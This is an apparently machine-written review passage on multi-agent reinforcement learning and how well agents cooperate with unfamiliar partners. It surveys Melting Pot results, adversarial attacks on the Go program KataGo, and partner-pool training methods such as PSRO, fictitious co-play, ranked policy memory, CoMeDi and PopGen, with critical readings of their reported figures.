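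The comparison is clearest in Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Prosocial A3C and OPRE agents did about as well in training as the individually rewarded versions, but their test scores were closer to random. According to Leibo and colleagues, the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Both versions trained at the same pace, so the gap in test scores more likely comes from the reward. Agents that share all their rewards have little reason to defect, so their partners get little practice with defectors.

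Clean Up was an exception. Only prosocial agents learned to play it significantly better than random, and an agent that never learns to clean the river can do little to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and trained each algorithm three times per substrate. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but the exceptions now included Prisoner's Dilemma, two versions of a game about overharvesting, and Stag Hunt, which a year earlier had been one of the main examples of prosocial agents doing worse. The agents and scenarios had changed, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other, but the 2021 finding now looks like a tendency with many exceptions. Shared rewards may also explain the low prosocial scores, because they make it harder for each agent to learn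 which of its own actions earned the reward, and some agents learn to leave the work to others.

The A3C algorithm, revised and renamed ACB, also rose from last place to first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is an added component that puts rewards of very different sizes on a common scale. If so, an engineering detail can affect these scores more than the choice of algorithm.

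In three groups of games (Collaborative Cooking, Running with Scissors and Capture the Flag), the agents "failed to generalize at all" and scored close to random. In most other games they beat the random agent but still had a lot of room for improvement.

Some of the scores are misleading. In the game Coins, the random agent did so badly that all the trained agents appeared strong, although none of them learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, the random agent scored highest. It stayed out of the way of the competent bots, while the trained agents interfered with them.

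### The contest and its winner

In a public contest in 2023, teams prepared agents for four substrates with 22 published scenarios, and the organisers then tested the entries on 51 new ones (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline. Some of the eight used reinforcement learning, but the winning team programmed its agents by hand.

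The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the rules that won the contest. In Territory: Rooms, where players claim walls for reward, the winner's agents open each episode with a fixed sequence of turns and beams. They treat any neighbour that does not do the same as a stranger, and later try to shoot it. The opening sequence is a convention in the sense used earlier, and it lets the agents tell their own group from everyone else. The rules score well with unfamiliar agents even though the two groups do not cooperate.

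Trivedi and colleagues found that the bots often did badly when playing with high-scoring entries. The top two teams did very well on a few substrates and very poorly on others. The organisers also suspect that the final scenarios resembled the published ones more than they had intended. All this weakens the evidence that the eight teams that beat the baseline made progress with unfamiliar partners. One top-six team's agents improved in two games after the team added scripted players to their training, which bears directly on the data argument.

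Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, raise further doubts about the ranking. They estimated each entry's separate abilities from its results and the cooperative demands of each scenario. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperative ability, and some lower-ranked entries were better at cooperating.

The organisers' next contest used agents built from language models. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), some did well in particular scenarios, but few did well across varied ones. These agents had not learned by playing together, so a shared pace of learning cannot explain the low scores. But the contest varied the setting as well as the partners, so the partners may not be the cause.

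### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak opponent

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program, and it plays far better than any human. It learned by self-play, with a single network playing both sides, so its training opponent was always exactly as skilled as itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in "visits", and about 64 per move are enough for superhuman play.

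In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. The researchers could query KataGo's network for its likely moves but not see its weights.

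When KataGo played without search, the first adversary beat it by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. This "cyclic" attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

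The adversary loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. KataGo therefore fails against one unusual strategy, not against weak players in general. Self-play gave it little incentive to use that strategy against itself. The same attack works on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts can learn to carry it out without a computer.

The cyclic weakness survived a very long training run, even though idealised forms of self-play converge, in theory, on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play also tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to discover.

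Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. KataGo's developer had already made the first, by starting a small share of the self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of the usual convolutional network, in case the weakness came from the type of network. In each case they then trained a fresh adversary against the result:

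| Repair | Adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits per move |
|---|---|
| Cyclic positions added to self-play (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The repairs helped against attacks the programs had already seen. After the nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but it still often lost to new variants of the cyclic attack. To a human, these variants differ only slightly and are equally easy to stop. This supports one assumption behind the data argument, that an agent may learn little about one opponent from playing another, even a closely related one.

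Adding variety also takes a lot of computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defence. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, but nobody had achieved this for KataGo as of its May 2024 network.

Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause. They suggest that an opponent "identical in strength and reasoning process" may discourage exploration. They reached this view by elimination and did not train a comparable program without self-play. They also allow that the fault could lie with deep learning more generally. Even if self-play is to blame, equal strength and identical reasoning always occurred together in KataGo's training, so we cannot determine from the Go results which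 of the two matters.

### Where the losses are large and where they are small

Agents lose little with unfamiliar partners when they can do their job in much the same way whoever else is present, as in Gathering and Pathfind. They lose much more when the best action depends on what the other agent will do next, and the Laser Tag results suggest that the loss grows when they cannot see that agent. Agents can also do badly when strangers behave in ways that the training reward discouraged, as when defectors exploited prosocial agents.

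The measured loss also depends on how researchers choose the unfamiliar partners. Lanctot and colleagues averaged over partners that differed only by random seed, and Leibo and colleagues averaged over bots with chosen habits. Wang and colleagues instead searched for the opponent that KataGo would do worst against. KataGo does extremely well against typical unfamiliar opponents, including professionals it has never played, but very badly in the worst case. The 71.7% loss in Laser Tag and the 97% defeat rate in Go are therefore not directly comparable.

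## Widening the data with stored policies

One way to give agents more varied partners is to save policies during training and bring them back later as partners. The saved set is called a partner pool. The main methods differ in how they fill the pool and how often they use each policy in it.

### Fictitious self-play

The idea comes from fictitious play, a game-theory method George Brown described in 1951, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners that respond only to each other's latest strategy cycle endlessly from rock to paper to scissors. If they instead respond to the average of all past play, their own average gradually approaches one third for each move.

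In 2015, Johannes Heinrich, Marc Lanctot and David Silver turned this into a training method, fictitious self-play, in which agents use reinforcement learning to approximate the best responses. Old strategies stay in the mixture, so an agent that forgets how to deal with them will do worse. But all the strategies come from one training run, so they may not include other conventions, as in the ten-lever game.

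### Policy-space response oracles

In fictitious play, every past policy has the same weight. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the method of Lanctot and colleagues, instead sets the weights according to how the stored policies perform against one another. The "oracle" is a learner that produces an approximate best response. The method works as follows:

1. Each player starts with one policy, which acts at random.
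2. The stored policies play one another in every combination, and the average returns go into a payoff table.
3. A solver uses the table to compute a mixture, which gives each stored policy a probability.
4. Each player trains a new policy. In every episode, the other players use policies drawn from their mixtures.
5. The new policies join the pool, new games fill the missing cells of the table, and the process returns to step 3.

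The stored policies do not learn during step 4, so the new policy trains in a stable environment and any single-agent algorithm will do.

A stag hunt shows both how the method works and where it can fail. As before, two stag hunters earn 4 each, a lone stag hunter earns 0, and hunting hare always earns 3. Suppose the hunters choose at the same time, without seeing each other. Against a random partner, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3, so the first new policy hunts hare. The payoff table for the row player is then:

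| Policy ↓ / Partner → | Random | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Random** | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 3 |

Any mixture of these two policies hunts stag at most half the time, but stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it more than three quarters of the time. Every further best response is therefore also hare, and the pool never gains a stag hunter. PSRO adds only policies that score well against the existing pool, and an unfamiliar partner may not play such a policy.

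The result changes if the hunters can watch each other first. The best response to a random partner is then to follow it, which earns 3.5 on average and works with both kinds of hunter. Even an unskilled partner can provide useful data if its behaviour varies and the learner can see it.

The choice of solver matters too, because a solver that gives a policy zero weight removes it from training. Lanctot and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability of $\gamma/(K+1)$ for each policy, where $K$ is the number of policies added to the random one. With ten added policies and $\gamma = 0.4$, each keeps at least 3.6%. One of their solvers, projected replicator dynamics, changes the weight $x_k$ of policy $k$ according to

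$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\big[(A\mathbf{y})_k - \mathbf{x}^{\top} A \mathbf{y}\big],$$

where $A$ is the player's payoff table and $\mathbf{y}$ is the other player's mixture. The first term in the brackets is the return of policy $k$, and the second is the average return of the player's whole mixture $\mathbf{x}$. Policies that earn more than the average gain weight, and the solver then raises any that have fallen below the minimum.

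### Deep cognitive hierarchies

The payoff table soon becomes unmanageable. With $K$ policies for each of $n$ players, it has $K^n$ cells, so ten policies per player gives 100 cells for two players and 100 million for eight. Each new policy may also have to relearn basic skills.

Lanctot and colleagues' parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies, fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at once. Level 0 acts at random. At each higher level, each player has one process that trains a single policy against a mixture of the other players' policies from that level and below. The processes exchange policies through a central disk, so some of their copies are slightly out of date. Each process estimates the mixture weights from incoming episodes, so it doesn't need a payoff table. For $n$ players and $K$ levels, total storage grows with $n^2K^2$ instead of $K^n$.

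For the gridworld games, the researchers used ten levels and two players, and therefore trained 20 networks where independent learning needs two. They again measured the share of reward that agents lose when paired with agents from other runs:

| Game and map | Trained together | Trained in separate runs | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, small2 | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser Tag, small3 | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
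| Laser Tag, small4 | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 90.15 | 91.49 | below 0 |

Independent learners had lost 34.2%, 62.5% and 71.7% on the three Laser Tag maps. The printed averages for small3 give a loss of about 13%, not 8.2%, but that is still a large improvement. On small4, pairs that had not trained together now made almost 16 tags between them instead of fewer than six, while the scores of pairs that had trained together fell only slightly.

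Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. The loss on small4 was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten.

These agents draw a policy from their final mixture in each episode. When Lanctot and colleagues used only the top-level policy, the losses were 14.7%, 27% and 11.8%. They conclude that agents need the mixture during play as well as in training. On small4, however, the top-level policy alone did better than the mixture.

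The method lowered scores in Gathering and Pathfind, where independent learners had already scored almost as well with strangers as with their training partners. In Pathfind, agents earned 90 points instead of 109 with their training partners, and 91 instead of 106 with strangers. One possible reason is that the final mixture still contains weak policies, and in Pathfind neither player scores until both arrive.

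In *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) offer a way to predict where varied partners are worth the extra training. Their "level of influence" is the mutual information $I(R; \vartheta \mid \varphi)$, which measures how much knowing the partner's policy $\vartheta$ reduces uncertainty about the agent's reward $R$, given the agent's own policy $\varphi$. They estimated it from saved self-play policies in four two-player games, each on four maps. Varied partners generally helped more where influence was higher, and giving those cases more of a fixed training budget worked better than dividing it equally.

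Varied partners cannot help if influence is zero, and they may not help even if it is high. For example, a greedy partner in Gathering may reduce an agent's reward without giving it any reason to act differently.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested PSRO and deep cognitive hierarchies on Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, and compared them with a neural-network version of fictitious self-play. Fictitious self-play produced agents that were harder to exploit, but PSRO and deep cognitive hierarchies won more from fixed opponents, including a random one. They suggest that training against specific weak opponents teaches agents to recognise and punish those opponents' mistakes. A pool can therefore improve results against the opponents it represents without giving the best protection against the worst case.

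### Fictitious co-play

Fictitious co-play fills its pool from separate training runs, so the partners in it can differ in their conventions as well as their skill. Strouse, McKee and colleagues developed it in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) for Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share the reward for every soup they deliver. The players put three tomatoes in a pot, wait for them to cook, fetch a dish and carry the soup to a counter, often in a kitchen so narrow that they block each other.

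In the first stage, the researchers train 32 agents in self-play, each with a different random seed. They keep three versions from each run: the untrained network, the finished agent, and the version whose reward is closest to half the finished agent's. In the second stage, they train one new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool of 96. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

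The separate runs require extra training, but saving old versions does not. Each run took a billion steps, and so did training the final agent, so the procedure used about 33 times as many steps as ordinary self-play.

Strouse and colleagues tested the final agent with three groups of held-out partners, which took no part in its training. One was a network that imitated recorded human play. They also removed the untrained and half-trained partners from the pool, and separately varied the partners' network designs. The table shows average soup deliveries per episode:

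| Held-out partner | Full pool | Finished partners only | Full pool, varied networks | Finished partners only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

The last two groups were trained the same way as the training pool, so the partner that imitates human play is the fairest test. With that partner, an agent trained on four runs with old versions included (12 partners) made 8.4 deliveries, while an agent trained with 32 finished partners made 4.7. Adding runs helped up to about 32 runs, then made little difference.

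This is some of the best evidence that agents trained together lack experience with less skilled partners. A pool of 32 fully trained agents already contains many conventions, yet adding earlier versions of the same agents more than doubled the score. Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained partners together, so the test doesn't show which matter more.

In a further experiment, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute episodes with a changing series of agents. After every second episode, they stated which of the last two partners they preferred. The comparison included agents trained by self-play, agents trained with an imitation of human play, and agents from "population play", in which 32 agents learn together in random pairings. People made more deliveries with the fictitious co-play agent than with any of these. They also preferred it to the others,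 although the preference over the agent trained with imitated human play was barely significant ($p = 0.047$). Removing the old versions from the pool lowered scores with people too.

One reason may be that people moved in only a small share of time steps. Self-play agents almost never meet a partner that moves so little, but an agent trained with unskilled partners is used to it. The fictitious co-play agent generally moved more than the other agents, and some participants remarked that certain partners knew to walk around them while others got stuck.

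Population play also trains 32 partners, so the number of partners alone cannot explain its lower score. However, it keeps no old versions of them, and when agents share all rewards it also encourages them to play alike. Either could be the cause.

Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool. The pool is also limited because every partner in it learned from the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an *Overcooked* kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where onion soup is more efficient, so all the fully trained self-play agents make it. When a person who prefers tomatoes starts a tomato soup, the fictitious co-play agent spoils it. More random seeds would not fix this, because onion soup would still be the better way to earn reward.

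*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) replaces the fixed list of partners with a generative model trained on simulated players. The model can then be adjusted using a small amount of human play, which could add preferences that the game's reward does not produce.

### Ranked policy memory

Ranked policy memory, the method that *RPM* introduced, needs only one training run. It repeats four steps:

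1. After each update, the program measures the return of the current policies in the training environment.
2. It files these policies under their return, in bins of width $\psi$. The bin labelled $\kappa$ covers returns from $\kappa$ up to, but not including, $\kappa + \psi$.
3. At the start of an episode, with probability $p$, it replaces every agent's policy. For each agent it draws a bin at random and then a policy at random from that bin. Otherwise, all agents use their current policies.
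4. It updates the current policies on the recorded episodes, using MAPPO.

Qiu and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5. In an invented example with $\psi = 2$, a run has saved seven policies:

| Bin | Returns of the stored policies | Chance of drawing from it, with ranks | Chance without ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.8 | 1/3 | 4/7 |
| 2 to 4 | 3.5 | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| 4 to 6 | 4.2, 5.7 | 1/3 | 2/7 |

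A return of exactly 4 belongs in the third bin. The formula printed in *RPM* assigns it to 0, which looks like a mistake because it contradicts the stated interval.

Sorting the stored policies into bins by return stops a long period of poor play from dominating the pool. In Stag Hunt, the memory eventually held more than 600 policies with low returns, most of them from early in training. Drawing at random from the whole memory would select mostly these policies, so the method draws a bin first, which gives every level of return the same chance.

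This addresses the problem caused by agents training at the same pace. In the earlier example with ten skill levels, drawing a stored policy separately for each agent can produce all 100 pairings, including a skilled agent with a beginner, once the run has reached the top level.

In those episodes, however, the program replaces every agent's policy with a stored one, so the learner does not take part. It learns from recordings of its earlier versions playing with one another, and PPO's clipping may limit how much it can learn from them. Suppose a stored policy chose a good action with probability 0.05 and the current policy gives it 0.5. If the update compares these probabilities, their ratio is 10. This is above the usual limit of 1.2, so the example cannot make the action any more likely.

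The pool also contains only one network's history, since all agents share weights. Sampling from it can pair versions of that network from different stages of training, but it can't introduce conventions that the agents never tried during the run.

### The six tests of ranked policy memory

Qiu and colleagues trained agents on six Melting Pot games and tested them in one scenario each. The bots had fixed habits:

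| Scenario | Agents under test | Bots | Best choice for the agents under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1 | 7 that yield | Play aggressively |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | 7 that hunt stag | Hunt stag |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 7 that cooperate | Defect |
| Clean Up | 3 | 4 that always clean the river | Only harvest |
| Pure Coordination | 7 | 1 that prefers one colour | Match the other player's colour |
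| Rational Coordination | 7 | 1 that prefers one colour | Match, ideally on the most valuable colour |

Ranked policy memory reportedly improved on MAPPO by "up to around 402% on average", or about five times MAPPO's return. It is unclear whether 402% is a maximum or an average. Such percentages can also be very large when the baseline is close to zero, and MAPPO did poorly in several scenarios.

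Another baseline used the stored policies without ranks, drawing the newest policy 70% of the time and an older one otherwise. It came close to ranked policy memory in Stag Hunt and Clean Up but did poorly in Prisoner's Dilemma and both coordination games.

The scenarios are a weak test of adapting to strangers. An agent can do well in the first four with one fixed habit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, an agent that always defects gets the best result without noticing anything about its partners, and in Clean Up an agent only has to stay in the orchard. In the two coordination games, each agent under test has six familiar partners and one stranger, so if meetings are random, about 86% of its meetings are with agents it trained with.

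Ranked policy memory also scored best with familiar partners in the training environment, so some of its advantage in the test scenarios may come from learning the game better. Comparing how much each method's returns drop when its partners change would help separate this effect from better generalisation to new partners, but the 402% figure compares only the test returns.

Qiu and colleagues also varied the bins in two games, with $\psi$ in brackets:

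| Scenario | Chosen bins | No ranks | Wider bins | Wider still | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination | 0.76 (0.01) | 0.22 | 0.40 (0.1) | 0.42 (0.5) | 0.36 (1) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10.56 (0.02) | 9.78 | 10.0 (0.2) | 6.35 (1) | 4.24 (5) |

Ranks made a large difference in Pure Coordination and a small one in Prisoner's Dilemma. In Prisoner's Dilemma, scores fell to 4.24 as the bins widened. This is odd because a $\psi$ large enough to put every policy in one bin is the same as having no ranks, so one might expect wider bins to bring scores closer to 9.78, the score without ranks. A few coarse bins may give too much weight to some rare policies, or the differences may be partly noise, since ranked policy memory was run with only three random seeds.

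Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good $\psi$ takes several attempts, and the values they use range from 0.01 to 1 across the six games. If they used scores in the test scenarios to choose $\psi$, the bots were not truly held out.

Return is also a crude measure of behaviour. Players committed to lever 3 and players committed to lever 7 both earn 1 point with their own partners, so they would land in the same bin even though they cannot work together. Two policies that play the same way may land in different bins if one plays slightly worse. Qiu and colleagues leave other ways of ranking policies to future work.

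### Successors to the ranked memory

Later methods still reuse past behaviour but change how the agent uses it. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the ranked memory is a static library, which helps an agent little when its teammates keep changing strategy. Its learner also has a pool of stored policies, but it searches recorded episodes for behaviour that earned teammates high rewards or opponents low ones. A second network then uses the retrieved behaviour to adjust the weights of the learner's policy. The paper reports better results than earlier methods in StarCraft, Overcooked and Melting Pot. The tests change the task and the environment along with the other agents, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from coping better with new partners.

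*Bidirectional Distillation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the whole memory with a single extra network. In each round of training, a random subset of the agents acts with this network while the others use their current policies. The program updates the network every five rounds, alternating between two steps. The first makes the network's choices more like those of the current policies, so it lags behind them and retains some of their past behaviour. The second pushes its choices away from theirs, to produce partners unlike any that have appeared in the run.

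Their experiments also retest ranked policy memory, on five scenarios in each of five games. They scaled the scores so that the worst of six methods gets 0 in each scenario and the best gets 1. Averaged over each game's scenarios, the results are:

| Game | MAPPO | Memory without ranks | Ranked policy memory | Bidirectional distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
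| Coop Mining | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Chicken | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Coins | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Ranked policy memory beat the unranked version in 17 of the 25 scenarios but beat plain MAPPO in only ten. Its advantage in Pure Coordination held up in all five scenarios. In Chicken, where Qiu and colleagues had reported a convincing win, it lost to MAPPO in all five, though the two teams used different versions of the game.

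These results also come from only three seeds, and the researchers were testing a rival to their own method. They kept the baselines' original settings, but Qiu and colleagues had not published a value of $\psi$ for Coop Mining or Coins, and the method is sensitive to that value. Even so, the retest makes it hard to treat the 402% gain as typical.

Feng and colleagues also trained a version without the step that pushes the extra network away. On Pure Coordination, it did about as well as ranked policy memory, although it used one trailing network instead of hundreds of stored policies. They suggest that copying errors add some useful variety. If the result holds in other games, much of the benefit of a ranked memory may come from partners that are slightly out of date and slightly different, rather than from the full range of skill among its stored policies.

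## Widening the data with partners designed to differ

A pool of stored policies covers many levels of skill, but it covers several conventions only if separate training runs happen to learn different ones. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in which two agents score only if they meet at one of four landmarks. They trained five pools of four self-play policies, each policy with its own random seed. On average, a pool covered 2.8 of the four landmarks, and in one pool all four policies settled on the same landmark.

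Teiletche and colleagues call this mode collapse, but chance alone would produce much the same result. If each run settled on one of the four landmarks at random, a pool of four runs would cover $4(1-0.75^4)$ landmarks on average, or about 2.7. Nothing steers a new run towards a landmark that the others have missed. Several methods add this steering while training the pool, and then train a final agent with partners from it.

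### Rewarding different behaviour

The most direct approach gives partners a bonus for choosing different actions in the same state. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) measures how much $n$ policies differ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a}\pi_i(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\bar\pi(a \mid s)},$$

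where $\bar\pi$ is the average of the policies. The divergence is zero if all the policies act alike. If one of two policies always turns left and the other always turns right, it is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Training adds $\alpha$ times the divergence to the reward, so a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to variety and less to doing the task well.

An earlier method, trajectory diversity (TrajeDi), compares whole episodes instead of single actions, and trains the pool and the final agent together. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, write the quantity it maximises as

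$$J(\text{BR}) + \alpha\,\text{JSD}_\gamma(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[J_{XP}(\text{BR},\pi_i) + J(\pi_i)\big].$$

BR is the final agent, which learns a best response to the pool. $J$ is a self-play score, and $J_{XP}(\text{BR},\pi_i)$ is the final agent's score with partner $i$.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, replace each partner's reward $r$ with $r - \alpha\log\bar\pi(a \mid s)$. A partner therefore earns more for actions that the pool as a whole rarely chooses. On average, the bonus is proportional to the entropy, or randomness, of the average policy. Teiletche and colleagues split this into two parts:

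$$H(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(\pi_i) + \text{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n).$$

The last term rewards differences between partners, and the other rewards randomness within each one. A partner that always turns left and one that always turns right have a combined entropy of 0.69, and so do two partners that each turn left or right at random. Zhao and colleagues describe an *Overcooked* partner, trained with this bonus, that throws an onion to a random spot.

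The method still worked well. The final agent was trained with a pool of three saved versions from each of five runs. When paired with a model that imitated human play, it scored higher in all five kitchens than agents trained by TrajeDi or by fictitious co-play with ten runs. When paired with people recruited online, it had the highest average score of the methods compared, about level with pairs of humans.

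Part of the gain came from meeting difficult partners more often. The probability of drawing partner $i$ is proportional to $\text{rank}_i^\beta$, and the partner the agent scores worst with has the highest rank. With five partners and $\beta = 1$, the agent meets the hardest partner in a third of its episodes and the easiest in a fifteenth. If it met them all equally often, it could raise its average score by improving with the easy ones and neglecting the rest.

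However, partners can act differently without following different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of two pairs of cooks who divide the work identically but take different routes around the kitchen, so they could swap partners without any loss. In a small test game, two players each go left or right several times without seeing the other's moves. Many conventions that all work together lead to one outcome, while a single convention that works with none of them leads to another. A method that rewarded different actions typically found only the conventions that work together.

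### Rewarding partners that fail together

Sarkar and colleagues instead measure difference by its effect on the score. Their method, CoMeDi, trains partners one at a time. Without its safeguard against sabotage, each new policy $\pi_n$ would maximise

$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \alpha\max_{k<n}J(\pi_n,\pi_k).$$

This is the policy's self-play score minus $\alpha$ times its cross-play score with the most compatible partner already in the pool. Suppose the first partner in the ten-lever game always picks lever 3. With $\alpha = 1$, a second lever-3 player would get $1 - 1 = 0$, while a lever-7 player would get $1 - 0 = 1$. Each new partner therefore scores higher by picking an unused lever, until the pool covers all ten. In the left-or-right game, the second partner consistently found the convention that the other method had missed.

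A partner can exploit this objective by recognising strangers and sabotaging the game, which lowers its cross-play score without requiring it to learn a new convention. In *Overcooked*, it could start by putting a plate in an odd place, where its usual partner would pick it up. It then cooks normally if the other player takes the plate, and sabotages the rest of the episode if not. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. A handshake barely lowers the self-play score, but it can make two nearly identical conventions look incompatible. An agent also learns little from a partner that has stopped cooperating, because none of the agent's actions will earn a reward.

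An earlier fix for sabotage in the card game Hanabi relies on hidden cards, so it does not work when players can see everything. CoMeDi uses mixed play instead. Each episode starts with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, then switches to pure self-play at a random moment, without any signal. Only rewards after the switch count. After a failed handshake, an agent can no longer be sure that the rest of the episode will be cross-play, so if it sabotages the game, it risks its own reward.

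Sarkar and colleagues tested this with two players on a line of five positions. The players score by landing on the same position, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The table shows how the second partner in the pool behaved as they gave mixed play more weight:

| Weight of mixed play | Self-play score | Cross-play score with the first partner | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Perfect cross-play games |
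|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

A partner trained without mixed play sometimes stepped off the line when paired with an unfamiliar agent. With too much mixed play, it began to copy the first partner, even though it was added to behave differently.

The safeguard also seemed to matter when agents played with people. In a study of 25 people in a narrow *Overcooked* kitchen, the agent trained with CoMeDi scored 3.68 on average. The same method without mixed play averaged 2.48, the method that rewarded different actions 2.24, and self-play 2.08. An expert human partner averaged 3.25.

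### Ruling out sabotage in every situation

In *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) define sabotage by a partner's training objective rather than its behaviour. They imagine a robot cook that shuts down for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. It may do this because its training put safety first, or because shutting down lowers the score of an agent that has not learned to keep away. In their definition, an objective encourages sabotage if a partner can score higher by making some situations hopeless for every possible teammate.

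Their method keeps adding to the pool. It alternates between training a new partner that exposes the current agent's weaknesses and training the agent with all the partners so far. The new partner $\pi$ tries to increase the agent's regret in state $s$,

$$V(s \mid \pi, \text{BR}(\pi)) - V(s \mid \pi, \pi^{\text{agent}}),$$

which is the return that the partner's best response would get from there, minus the return that the agent gets. If training measured regret only at the start of each episode, the robot cook would do very well. It can finish the meal with its best response, which never comes too close, but not with a clumsier agent. *ROTATE* therefore also measures regret in the states that the partner reaches later, both with its best response and with the agent. It adds a reward for how much a best response could still earn from those states. Once the robot has shut down, no teammate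 can earn anything, so it loses that reward.

In a five-step test game, one action ends the game with a penalty. Partners trained only on regret measured from the start of the game were almost certain to choose that action in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. With the full method, the probability of choosing it was close to zero in all of them.

Tests with held-out partners covered a foraging game and five *Overcooked* kitchens. The final agent had the highest average score in all but one kitchen, where each cook can work alone. Training with more cooperative partners helped in foraging, but in one kitchen the agent did better with held-out partners after training with moderately cooperative partners than after training with the most cooperative ones.

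One of the weaker baselines updates the partner, its best response and the agent at the same pace. Wang, Rahman and colleagues suggest that this may make it harder for different conventions to emerge, which is similar to the argument about same-pace training. But the baseline also has a different objective, so its low scores are weak evidence about the effect of pace.

### Partners written by a language model

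Teiletche and colleagues use a language model to decide in advance how partners should differ. Their method, PopGen, works as follows:

1. The model reads a description of the game and proposes many styles of play, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot. A second query selects the best ones.
2. The model writes each style as a Python program.
3. The program plays several episodes, and another model judges whether its behaviour fits the description. If it does not fit well enough, an adviser model suggests changes and the program is rewritten.
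4. The final agent trains with the finished programs and meets difficult ones more often.

They compared pools in four games, each with four held-out partners that researchers had scripted by hand. Fictitious co-play used 12 stored policies, and the other methods used four partners each. The table shows average scores:

| Training pool | Meeting at landmarks | Foraging | Predator and prey | *Overcooked* |
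|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.70 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 121 |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 86 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.45 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 34 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 41 |
| Finished self-play policies | 1.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 63 |

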